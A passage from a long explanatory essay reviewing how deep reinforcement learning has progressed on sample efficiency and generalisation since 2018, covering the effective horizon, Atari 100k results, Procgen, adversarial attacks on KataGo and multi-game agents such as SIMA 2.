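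Using the gradient still seems to make training more precise. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) got similar accuracy from evolution strategies and GRPO on four tasks, but evolution strategies moved the weights about 90 to 100 times as far, mostly in directions that had little to do with the task. After the model was trained on all four tasks in turn with evolution strategies, its score on a general-knowledge test had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8%, while with GRPO it had risen slightly. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) had already raised the concern about forgetting. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) disputes that evolution strategies are to blame and attributes the forgetting to overfitting on small training sets. Hoy's team did use only 200 examples per task. The number of weights also still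 matters. In *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026), a study of models that control robots, GRPO benefited much more than an evolutionary method from having more weights to adjust.

### What people already know

A good starting point also makes the combination lock easier to open. A policy that gets each choice right 90% of the time opens the ten-choice lock in 35% of episodes and the 20-choice lock in 12%. People rarely start a new task by acting at random, and *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much their prior knowledge helps them.

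They built a platform game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and enemies. Then they redrew it to hide familiar cues, leaving the layout and the shortest solution unchanged. They recruited 120 people online for each version, without explaining the goal to them. The table gives average completion times.

| Version of the game | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 |
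| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Plain blocks replace objects | 4.3 |
| Background textures resemble platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Harmful objects look attractive and useful ones look harmful | 6.1 |
| Platforms and ladders all look different from one another | 7.6 |
| Decoy blocks conceal where the objects are | 7.7 |
| All these visual cues hidden at once | 20 |

Players died about 40 times on average in the hardest version, compared with 3.3 times in the original. Many gave up, and some said they could finish only by memorising the game. The most useful piece of knowledge, and one of the most general, was that anything standing out from the background is worth investigating.

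The full game was too hard for the RL agents of the time, so the researchers tested an agent on a smaller one. The agent earned a curiosity bonus for reaching situations it could not yet predict well. Hiding the meaning of objects, their locations or the usable surfaces made no significant difference, but hiding visual similarity nearly doubled the experience the agent needed, probably because its type of network has a built-in tendency to treat similar-looking patches alike. The reported averages cover only runs that succeeded.

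This makes it hard to interpret the comparison between a person's few minutes of learning and an agent's many hours. The person has had years of experience with objects, gravity and often other games, while the network starts with random weights. Some of the gap therefore reflects this difference in knowledge rather than the learning algorithm.

However, the experiment does not show that knowledge explains the whole gap. In a simple version of the game that both could play, people needed about 3,000 actions with the normal graphics and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, while the agent needed about 4 million either way. Removing the cues therefore reduced the human advantage from a factor of roughly 1,300 to roughly 600. But these players still understood arrow keys and expected objects to persist and things to fall, so the remaining factor of 600 does not reflect the algorithm alone.

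Whether a comparison between people and agents is fair depends on its purpose. Someone who wants a robot to learn a job cares how much practice it needs given what it knows at the start, so Irpan's complaint holds even if people start with far more knowledge. A fair comparison of the learning methods themselves would have to give the agent comparable knowledge or count the person's earlier life as training. Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, Dubey's team hid rewards in what looked like empty space and placed a princess in plain view. Reaching the princess ended the game. People went straight to her, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

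### The effective horizon

If some tasks resemble the combination lock and others do not, a theory should predict which ones deep RL will solve. Laidlaw and colleagues assembled 155 simplified tasks from Atari games, other video games and grid worlds, all with fully predictable results for each action. For each task they computed a complete table of situations, actions and rewards, sometimes covering tens of millions of situations. They could then calculate the best policy exactly and check whether an agent had found it.

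One simple policy is to calculate the value of each action as if all later actions would be random, and always take the action with the highest value. This policy was optimal in 104 of the 155 tasks. PPO, a widely used successor to TRPO, solved 80 of those 104 tasks within 5 million steps, but only 15 of the other 51.

The effective horizon extends this idea to tasks that need some planning. Consider a simple algorithm that, at each step, tries every possible sequence of the next k actions. It follows each sequence with m episodes' worth of random play, averages the returns, and commits to the first action of the best sequence. With A actions and T steps, the experience it needs is:

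T² · Aᵏ · m = T² · Aᴴ, where H = k + log_A(m)

The effective horizon is the value of H for the best choice of k and m. It is roughly the number of steps over which the agent has to try every sequence of actions because random play reveals too little to guide it. On a lock with a single reward at the end, random play almost never succeeds, so H is about as long as the lock. With a reward for each correct choice, H is small and hardly grows with the lock's length, even if the agent receives the same total only at the end. Under this theory, an agent needs far less experience to learn from a delayed reward than from one that random play hardly ever finds.

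For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, H is at most 10.2. PPO and DQN both solved that task in under 1.5 million steps, while the worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵ steps. Across the tasks each algorithm solved, the amount of experience predicted from H had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount PPO needed and 0.74 with the amount DQN needed. The two algorithms' results correlated with each other at 0.77. H also predicted whether PPO would succeed with 86% accuracy.

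It was less good at predicting how much a shaped reward would help, with correlations of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, and an older measure did better for DQN. Calculating H also requires the full table of the task, which nobody has for a real robot, so it is mostly useful for explaining results after the fact. It also leaves out generalisation, the ability to use what worked in one situation in another that resembles it.

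A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), addressed two of the gaps. It added chance to the tasks by making the agent repeat its previous action 25% of the time, and it replaced the table of averages with a neural network, which has to generalise between situations. The algorithm still explored purely at random. It did as well as PPO and DQN on 85% of the tasks that both solved, and it never succeeded where both failed. This is good evidence that deep RL's successes on these benchmarks came mostly from tasks in which random behaviour already reveals a lot about good behaviour. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) offers a theoretical reason for the pattern, arguing that deep RL algorithms approximate a policy that similarly fails to account for its own later choices.

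Replacing the random play in the definition with a better starting policy usually shortens the effective horizon. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan tested this on 82 of their tasks, using policies trained on human play or similar tasks, and H predicted the change in how much experience PPO needed. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) applies the idea to agents that can take "thought actions", which change the agent's internal state but not the world. If the starting policy already contains useful behaviour that a thought can trigger, the agent only has to discover that thought, which can take far less exploration than discovering every action that follows.

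## Did game-playing agents come to learn as fast as people?

Atari games provide the longest record of how much experience deep RL needs, because researchers have tested agents on the same games since 2013. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined six published improvements to DQN in a single agent. Its median score over 57 games reached the human level after about 18 million frames, which at 60 frames per second is the 83 hours of play that Irpan cites. The previous best was 70 million frames, or about two weeks of play. DQN had not reached that level after 200 million frames, or 39 days.

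Hessel and colleagues removed Rainbow's six improvements one at a time and found that two mattered most. One was replaying steps more often when the network had predicted their results badly. The other was adding up the actual rewards of three steps before relying on an estimate. After 200 million frames, which took about ten days on one graphics chip, Rainbow's median score was 223% of the human score, compared with 79% for DQN.

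Irpan stressed that the problem went beyond Atari. Simulated robots needed between 100,000 and 10 million steps to learn a task, even though the simulator usually gave the agent the position and speed of every joint instead of images to interpret.

### The Atari 100k test

In 2019 researchers introduced Atari 100k, a test that measures how fast agents learn instead of their final score. An agent gets 100,000 actions in each of 26 games and learns each game separately. The emulator repeats every action for four frames, so the agent gets 400,000 frames per game, or one hour and 51 minutes of play. Rainbow's 18 million frames were 45 times as many.

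The scores are human-normalised, so a score of 1 matches the human reference. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the people who set that reference had played each game for two hours. The people and the agent therefore had about the same amount of practice at each game, though the people also brought the prior knowledge that Dubey's team measured.

A few very high scores can raise the mean of the 26 scores a lot, while the median doesn't reflect how far the other games' scores lie above or below it. Many recent papers therefore use the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of all results and averages the rest.

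### What each new agent added

The group that introduced the test also introduced an agent, SimPLe, which trained a network to predict a game's next screen and reward, then trained its policy on those predictions. SimPLe looked far more efficient than Rainbow, but Rainbow's designers had tuned it for 200 million frames. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019) reports that in a like-for-like comparison Rainbow beat SimPLe's scores with less experience and less computation. A replay memory can partly replace a learned model, since it also supplies situations, actions and results to train on. It covers only what the agent has already tried, but it contains no prediction errors.

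Rainbow could also be improved at longer training times. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) describes a version that came close to the original's final median score with a twentieth of the data, after training for 7.5 hours on one graphics chip.

Ye, Liu and colleagues introduced EfficientZero, which added search, in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021). It builds on MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns a model of the game instead of receiving the rules. The model works on a compressed list of numbers computed from the screen, and the agent uses it to search through possible continuations before acting. Rewards alone give the model little to learn from in two hours, so EfficientZero also trains it to predict the list for the next screen. This provides a target at every step, even without a reward. LeCun had recommended this kind of learning in his cake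 analogy. EfficientZero's mean score was 1.90 and its median 1.16, while the best earlier median was about 0.41.

Bigger, Better, Faster (BBF), from 2023, got similar results without search or imagined play. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) lists what BBF changed. BBF used a much larger network and, like EfficientZero, learned to predict descriptions of future situations. It also raised the replay ratio, the number of updates to the network per step of play. DQN made one update every four steps, whereas BBF at its best made eight every step, 32 times as many.

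So many updates on so little data can make a network overfit to its earliest experience. BBF counters this by resetting part of the network at intervals and retraining it from the replay memory. Because that memory holds everything the agent has seen, retraining takes more computation but doesn't require new play.

DreamerV3, also from 2023, trains its policy entirely on sequences imagined by a learned model. It was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations. That task has rare rewards and takes thousands of decisions, yet DreamerV3 used the same settings for it as for Atari. EfficientZero V2, from 2024, extended search to tasks with continuous actions, such as robot control. It samples a few candidate actions, spends most of its search on the promising ones, and uses its latest model to re-estimate how much reward to expect from situations it met earlier.

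### The position in 2026

The table compares results on the 26 games. In *From Observations to Events*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran DreamerV3, Simulus (a 2025 agent with a learned model) and EASimulus, their own extension of Simulus. The BBF figures are those listed in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026). A dash means that the sources for that agent do not give the figure.

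| Agent | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean | Games above the human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 1.15 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 10 |
| Simulus | 1.61 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 12 |
| EASimulus | 1.82 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 12 |
| EfficientZero | 1.90 | 1.16 | – | – |
| BBF | 2.25 | 0.92 | 1.05 | 12 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2.43 | 1.29 | – | – |

EfficientZero V2 has the highest mean and median in the table. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning* reports that its method had a higher interquartile mean than every agent it was compared with, including BBF. Peng and colleagues excluded agents that use search from their comparison. The best median in the table rose most in 2021, then only from 1.16 to 1.29 over the next three years.

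The ranking near the top is uncertain because the same agent gets different scores in different papers. *Simulus* (2025) reports an interquartile mean of 0.99 and 13 games above the human reference, but Peng's team got 0.91 and 12 when they ran the program. *Simulus* reports an interquartile mean of 0.49 for DreamerV3, while Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) report 0.54 in *NASDAQ*.

More computation can still raise the score if the designer uses it well. Feigenbaum and colleagues ran BBF with two updates per step instead of eight, to save computation, and got an interquartile mean of 0.84. They then trained five BBF networks together and averaged their Q-values, which cancels some of the errors in each. This raised the score to 0.96 but took about eight times the computation. A single network of similar total size used 14 times as much computation as BBF and scored only 0.72, probably because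 it overfitted.

Simulated robots have improved less by Irpan's measure. Peng's team gave another version of their agent 500,000 decisions on each of ten difficult control tasks, and it averaged 724 points out of a possible 1,000. That much experience is still within the range Irpan gave in 2018, but the newer tasks are harder because the agent had to work from images.

### The 20-minute milestone

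The 2016 survey by Grace's team set a stricter standard than Atari 100k. Its milestone allowed 20 minutes of play, which is 72,000 frames or 18,000 actions, and the median forecast for reaching it was about the start of 2023. In 2021, EfficientZero beat the human reference on at least half of the 26 Atari 100k games, with a median score of 1.16, but it used more than five times as much play as the milestone allowed.

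The milestone was also stricter than the test in one respect, because it covered half of Atari games in general, whereas the test used 26 games chosen by researchers. But it was more lenient in requiring the agent to beat only novices, who should be easier to beat than the practised players behind the human reference. Results after two hours of play also don't show whether an agent would have passed at 20 minutes. The forecasters were therefore roughly right about the pace of progress, although these results do not meet the milestone as they worded it.

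### What the averages hide

Peng and colleagues' scores for individual games show how uneven the learning is. EASimulus had a mean score of 1.82, well above human level, but beat the human reference on fewer than half of the games.

| Game | Random play | Human reference | EASimulus | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 236.5 | 8.15 |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 87.4 | 7.28 |
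| Krull | 1,598 | 2,665.5 | 9,065 | 6.99 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20 | 1.15 |
| Ms Pacman | 307.3 | 6,951.6 | 1,430.5 | 0.17 |
| Alien | 227.8 | 7,127.7 | 740 | 0.07 |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 42,054.7 | 1,405.9 | 0.03 |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571.3 | 100 | 0.00 |

Breakout, Boxing and Krull account for almost half of the total, and without them the mean falls to 1.08. On seven of the 26 games, EASimulus scored less than a fifth of the way from random play to the human reference. None of the seven agents in Peng's comparison made real progress in Private Eye, a detective game in which points are rare.

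The full set of 57 games contains more of these. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, an agent has to carry out a long series of correct actions before it earns its first point. Atari 100k leaves that game out, and Feigenbaum and colleagues describe its 26 games as not requiring advanced exploration or memory. So the 2018 figure for Rainbow and the later figures measure different things, and the 45-fold reduction in play overstates the progress on Atari as a whole.

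Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, criticises the selection more sharply, arguing that the test's creators favoured games on which either SimPLe or Rainbow did well. She also argues that researchers assumed the best methods at 200 million frames would also be the best at 100,000 actions, so they compared new agents with the wrong old ones and drew wrong conclusions from the test.

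Korkmaz trained seven older forms of Q-learning under both conditions. With 100,000 actions, the dueling network, a simple design from 2016, had a median of 0.23, more than twice that of any of the other six. It beat methods that learn the whole range of possible returns instead of the average. Those methods do better with plenty of data but need more of it to get started. DrQ, an agent that learns from slightly altered copies of each screen, had a reported gain of 82% over a data-efficient version of Rainbow. DrQ was built on the dueling network, and its gain over that network was 11%.

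This is a strong objection to many claims that one low-data method is better than another. It is a weaker objection to the claim that agents learn faster than in 2018, because the dueling network's median was only a fifth of EfficientZero's.

The human reference is also modest. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* replaces it with human world records, and on that scale no agent averages 80%, however long it trains. The second-best is Agent57, a DeepMind program from 2020, at 76%. Agent57 beat the ordinary human reference on all 57 games, including Montezuma's Revenge, helped by rewards for reaching new situations, but it needed tens of billions of frames. Researchers still train agents for a long time on difficult games. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) uses 200 million frames per game on ten of them.

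A newer kind of test counts the actions an agent takes. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) uses 25 games whose rules the agent has to work out while playing. For each level an agent clears, the official score squares the ratio of the actions people needed to the actions the agent needed, so an agent that takes ten times as many gets 1% of the credit. Later levels count for more. Adding a learned model to an exploration program raised the program's score by 0.31 points out of 100. The squaring makes slow learners look especially bad, but the score does measure how quickly an agent learns to clear levels, whereas Atari 100k measures how well it plays after two hours.

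### Whether imagined practice counts

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, questioned in 2021 whether EfficientZero's two hours were comparable to a person's. He imagined someone who plays chess against a computer for 15 minutes, until the rules are clear, and then spends 8,000 years playing against himself in his head. Byrnes argued that such practice still matters when comparing how machines and brains learn, even if it takes place inside a model.

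A rough count of replayed steps supports him. Rainbow made one update every four steps, using 32 stored steps each time, so it replayed each step eight times on average. By the time it reached human level, after 4.5 million steps, it had replayed about 36 million steps, counting repeats. If BBF also uses 32 steps per update, it replays each of its 100,000 steps about 256 times, for a total of about 26 million. By this count, BBF needed 1/45 as much new experience as Rainbow but about 70% as much replay, and it used a much larger network.

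Learned models can require even more computation. *JEDI* (Lim, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists training times for a single Atari 100k run on a modern graphics chip, ranging from 7 hours for one agent to 168 for another. That is roughly 4 to 90 hours of computation for each hour of play. Rainbow's ten-day runs took about a quarter of an hour per hour of play, on an older chip.

One reply to Byrnes is that people may rehearse too, without being aware of it. DeepMind (2019) notes that neuroscientists have explained brain recordings with a form of experience replay that favours the most important memories. Nobody knows how much such rehearsal adds to a person's two hours of play, so it is hard to say whether the person or the agent has practised more.

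The other reply is that someone training a robot would gladly run a computer for a week to avoid a month of wear on the machine. Irpan's complaint was about how much real experience agents need, and imagined practice does not add to that amount. Byrnes accepted that this makes the methods useful. His objection therefore counts against the claim that agents now learn as people do, but not against the methods' practical value.

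The exchange works only when the model is good enough. *Stealing That Free Lunch*, a 2025 paper, examines agents that supplement their real experience with steps generated by a model. These agents did well on one standard set of simulated control tasks, but their performance could drop sharply on another set with similar tasks and the same physics software. Atari 100k is also a favourable case for modelling. As Lim and colleagues point out, its games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

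### Practice without limit

Irpan had suggested that researchers could ignore sample efficiency in games, where experience is easy to generate. OpenAI and DeepMind did this with two of the most complicated competitive video games.

OpenAI Five played the full five-against-five version of Dota 2. Five copies of one network each controlled a hero, and they learned by self-play from random initial weights, using a policy-gradient method called PPO. They were rewarded for intermediate achievements as well as for winning. In April 2019 the program beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. It then played the public over a few days and won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games. According to OpenAI, it had by then played about 45,000 years of Dota over ten months of training. A professional who had played for 20,000 hours would have a little over two years of total playing time.

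The match still differed from ordinary professional play. Both teams had to choose from 17 heroes, while the full game has more than 100, and could not use some items that let a player control several units at once. The program also received the state of the game as numbers instead of reading it from the screen.

DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a war game in which each player manages an economy and an army and sees only part of the map. It first learned to imitate about 18 years' worth of human games, then improved through RL in a league of agents. Some of these agents trained only to find weaknesses in the others, so that the main agents could not settle on a strategy that was easy to counter. By one estimate, the league played 13,300 years of StarCraft.

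An early version of AlphaStar beat two professionals in December 2018, but it played only one of the three races, on one map, and could see all visible areas of the map at once. The final version, in 2019, played all three races, with limits on what it could see and how fast it could act that DeepMind had agreed with a professional player. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, and ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official European server. The researchers in the 2016 survey had expected a program to beat the best StarCraft players by mid-2022. AlphaStar came close to that three years early, though Grandmaster covers the top 200 players in a region and the milestone was to beat the very best.

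Both programs met most of Irpan's conditions for success, so their results do not contradict his complaint about sample efficiency. They show that the policy gradient, which Recht had dismissed as disguised random search, could master very long and complicated games given enough computation. OpenAI Five is stronger evidence than AlphaStar against Kurenkov's doubts about learning from scratch, because AlphaStar began by learning from human games. But Kurenkov had already allowed that pure RL might handle complex video games.

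This approach is impractical without a simulator, because a thousand physical machines running day and night would need 45 years to collect as much experience as OpenAI Five did.

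## Do trained agents cope with situations they were not trained on?

Atari scores normally come from the same games that the agents trained on. In supervised learning, researchers hold back some examples for testing, because a network can do well on its training examples by memorising them. Irpan repeated a joke that deep RL was the only area of machine learning where it was "socially acceptable to train on the test set". He accepted that this is harmless if the agent will only work in the environment it trained in, but expected it to do badly anywhere else.

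Developers could train a DQN on one Atari game and then on a second, but Irpan saw no guarantee that its earlier learning would help, and he said people usually didn't expect it to.

### Partners and opponents from elsewhere

A trained agent can play worse against an unfamiliar opponent even when the game stays the same. Irpan and his colleagues studied a simple two-player game with a known formula for perfect play. They trained an agent against a perfect opponent until it did well, then tested it against an opponent that made mistakes. Its performance dropped, probably because the mistakes led to positions that never came up in training.

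The laser-tag agents that Irpan cited came from *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot et al., 2017). Two agents moved around a map, each seeing only the area around it. An agent scored a point each time it hit the other twice with a beam of light. The researchers trained several pairs that differed only in random seed, then swapped partners between pairs. On the smallest map, agents that had trained together scored a combined 30.4 points per episode, while mixed pairs scored 20.0, a loss of 34%. On two larger maps, the losses were 63% and 72%.

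These are combined scores, so the drop means that agents from different runs hit each other less often, not that one agent was beating the other. When the same researchers replaced laser tag with collecting apples, where neither agent needs the other, swapping partners lowered the score by only 0.3%.

Lanctot and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by training each agent against a mixture of policies instead of a single partner. The losses on the three maps fell to 5.5%, 8.2% and 15%. On the largest map, the score of mixed pairs rose from 5.7 to 15.9 points, while pairs that had trained together scored slightly less than before. Much of the original failure therefore came from narrow training, not from a limit on what the networks could learn.

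### Sticky actions

Atari games are deterministic, and in the standard emulator they start the same way every time. A program can therefore get a high score by memorising a good sequence of moves, without reacting to the screen.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with a program called the Brute. It records every sequence of actions it has tried and mostly repeats the best one, with an occasional random change. In an earlier evaluation, it outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

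Sticky actions were introduced to tell memorised sequences from real skill. At every time step, there is a 25% chance that the emulator repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. An agent that responds to the screen can correct for this, but a memorised sequence soon goes wrong. The score of the Brute, which memorises sequences, fell from 6,909 to 308 in Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 in Space Invaders. The scores of DQN, which responds to the screen, changed little in all five games tested, going from 3,501 to 3,123 in Asterix and from 673 to 687 in Space Invaders.

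DQN had therefore learned more than a fixed list of movements. But sticky actions only slightly disturb the agent in a game it was trained on, so this test could not show whether DQN would cope with a new level.

### How many levels an agent needs

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a simple platform game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and must reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could train agents on a fixed set and test them on new ones. They did the same with randomly generated mazes, in which the agent could see only the nearby squares. The table gives the percentage of levels solved. A dash means they did not test that number of levels.

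| Training levels | CoinRun, training levels | CoinRun, new levels | Mazes, training levels | Mazes, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 98 | 85 | 92 | 68 |
| 4,000 | 98 | 96 | 93 | 78 |
| 16,000 | 98 | 98 | 99 | 87 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 99 | 98 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 99 | 99 |

With 100 training levels, the agent solved nearly all of them but failed a third of new ones. The gap in success rate shrank to about two percentage points with 4,000 training levels in CoinRun, but the mazes required 64,000. These results are for the better of two network designs. A smaller network of the kind used in DQN solved only 88% of new CoinRun levels after training on 16,000.

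Some standard remedies from supervised learning also helped, such as penalising large weights or covering random patches of the screen during training. Adding randomness to the agent's actions during training helped more than any of these.

The same group built Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels to score as well on new levels as on the training levels. In many of the games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also improved the agent's score on the training levels. This supports Irpan's suggestion that more varied environments could make learning easier.

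The researchers also presented the levels in a fixed order, as Atari games do. The agent started every episode on level one and advanced only by finishing a level. Agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. Shuffling the levels showed that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general. A rising score in a game with a fixed sequence of levels is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to play that kind of game.

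Procgen and CoinRun show that deep RL can generalise if it has enough variety to learn from. But it needs much more variety than people do, who can usually manage the eleventh level of a platform game after finishing ten. The test levels also come from the same generator as the training levels, with the same rules and goals, so doing well on them does not show that an agent could learn a different game any faster.

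A small gap can also mislead, because an agent that plays badly everywhere has a small gap too. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, therefore compared agents with random play on the same levels. After a short training run on 200 levels, agents were clearly better than random on new levels in five of eight games. In Heist, they scored 2.88 and random play scored 3.15. Longer training raised the Heist score on the training levels to about twice that of random play, but did not improve it on new ones.

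Results also depended on how the agent chose its actions during the test. In Miner, random play scored 1.17 on new levels. The trained networks scored 5.93 when they drew each action according to its probability, but only 0.60 when they always took the most probable action. In another game, Fruitbot, always taking the most probable action worked better. Keshari examined eleven earlier research programs that tested agents on new levels and found that all of them drew actions by probability, but nine did so without an explicit setting for the test. Because training was short, these results are a poor guide to what deep RL can achieve on Procgen, but they show that the same network can score far above random play or below it, depending on a detail that researchers often leave to a default.

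### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Irpan suspected that self-play might avoid the laser-tag problem if both players improved at the same pace, because each would keep challenging the other. Go seemed an ideal case. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by self-play much as AlphaZero did and is far stronger than any human.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own moves. While planning, it could query KataGo's network for its response to a position, but it had no access to the network's weights.

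One adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. The researchers added a rule to KataGo that prevented this, then trained another adversary. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it. It won more than 97% of games when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman, and 72% even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Training the new adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

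Even amateurs could beat the adversary, which won by leading KataGo into a particular kind of blunder. It also beat other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts learned the strategy well enough to beat several such programs consistently without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. One came from KataGo's developer, who had already started some of its self-play games from hand-written positions containing the dangerous rings. In another, the researchers trained KataGo over nine rounds, in which it learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the improved KataGo. Each defence worked well against the attacks KataGo had trained on, but new adversaries still found ways to win. In the table, search means the number of positions KataGo examined per move. For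 the December 2023 version, 64 were enough for superhuman play.

| Defence | Attack | Search | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Tricking KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| More hand-written positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by the ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
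| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by a newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

In the two-stone attack, KataGo needlessly gave the stones away, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. The newly trained adversary in the last row used less than 5% as much computation as the KataGo version it beat.

The defences made KataGo harder to beat. The original adversary won 97% of games against an undefended version that examined 4,096 positions per move, and 72% when it examined 10 million. The rates against the defended versions, 56% and 42% at 65,536 positions, are lower than both. But the new ring attacks were only slight variations on the old one. People find them all about equally easy to defend against, whereas KataGo had to learn each variation separately.

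For their third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. Ring attacks beat that version too, so the type of network was not the cause. The researchers suspect self-play, because a program that only meets copies of itself may never explore the positions in which it is weak. If so, KataGo's problem is a milder form of what happened in laser tag. DeepMind included agents that looked for weaknesses in AlphaStar's league for this reason, but the nine-round experiment suggests that adding such opponents does not guarantee that a program can withstand new ones.

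KataGo still beats the best humans when they play normally. But its losses to opponents who look for weaknesses show that an agent's average results are a poor guide to its worst ones, especially if someone can practise against a fixed copy of it. Irpan's complaint therefore still holds for such opponents, even in a game where deep RL has been extremely successful.

### One network, many games

DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, was a single network that could do about 600 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It learned by imitating recordings instead of by trial and error. Most of its game recordings came from separate RL agents, each trained on one game, so Gato combined skills those agents had already learned.

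In *Mixture-of-World Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a single agent by RL on all 26 games of the Atari 100k test. Its learned model contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a router chooses which to use for each game. Similar games also share the part that interprets the screen. The agent's mean score was 110.4% of the human reference, compared with 114.2% when the researchers ran STORM, an earlier agent that uses a separate network for each game. The shared agent took up half as much storage as STORM's 26 networks.

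The shared agent's results largely rebut the complaint that a network can only be good at one game, but they do not show that learning one game helps with another. The agent got the same 100,000 actions per game as STORM, or 2.6 million across all 26 games, and scored slightly lower. If knowledge from one game had greatly helped with the others, the agent should have scored higher with that much play, or needed less play for the same score. It was also told which game it was playing, and was tested only on the games it had trained on.

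Even learning many games at once took some work. When the researchers trained STORM on all 26 games with only a label to identify each one, it failed to learn effectively and confused the games with one another when predicting screens.

The same method did look more efficient on Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks. It succeeded in 74.5% of attempts after 15 million steps, while an earlier multi-task agent had reached 72.9% after 100 million. But the earlier agent had shorter episodes and no learned model. The newer method may therefore have needed fewer steps because it practised in its learned model, not because it shared knowledge between tasks.

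### Games the agent has never played

To learn new games faster, an agent has to learn something that applies beyond the games it knows. DeepMind tried to achieve this with RL alone in XLand, a 3D world in which a program generates both the landscapes and the rules of the games. DeepMind's 2021 agents could play some unfamiliar XLand games without further training. Its 2023 Adaptive Agent, which kept its memory between attempts, could work out new tasks within a few tries, about as quickly as people. XLand is the best evidence that varied experience can make RL agents adaptable without human examples. But as in Procgen, the same generator produced both the old and new tasks, and the agents needed billions of steps of practice before they could learn this quickly.

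*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a DeepMind agent that plays commercial 3D games and relies much more on human data. It starts from Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, which had already been trained on large amounts of text and images. The team then trained it to imitate recordings of people playing, paired with written instructions for what they were doing, and finally used RL on tasks where success could be checked automatically. Like a human player, the agent sees only the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse.

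The team tested it on two games it had not trained on: Minecraft, which Gemini's training data would have covered extensively, and ASKA, a Viking survival game that came out only in 2024. In Minecraft it succeeded at least once at 26 of 50 kinds of task, whereas its predecessor, SIMA 1, had succeeded at two. In both games its success rate was more than 10 percentage points above SIMA 1's. The tests were hard for people too. On their first attempt, people who had never played the games succeeded at only about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of the ASKA tasks, though after two or three tasks they had learned how the game worked.

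SIMA 2 also improved in ASKA, an unfamiliar game, without new human recordings. Gemini generated tasks and scored videos of the agent's attempts from 0 to 100, and the agent trained on the results. On a fixed set of tasks, its scores rose over several rounds until they passed 50, the threshold for success. The agent was learning by trial and error, although the scores came from a model trained on human data.

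### Was there an "ImageNet for control"?

Irpan hoped for an equivalent of ImageNet in control that would serve as a general starting point for new tasks. OpenAI had tried to create one in 2016 with Universe, a large collection of games and other software for training agents, but Irpan had heard that it was too difficult for the agents of the time.

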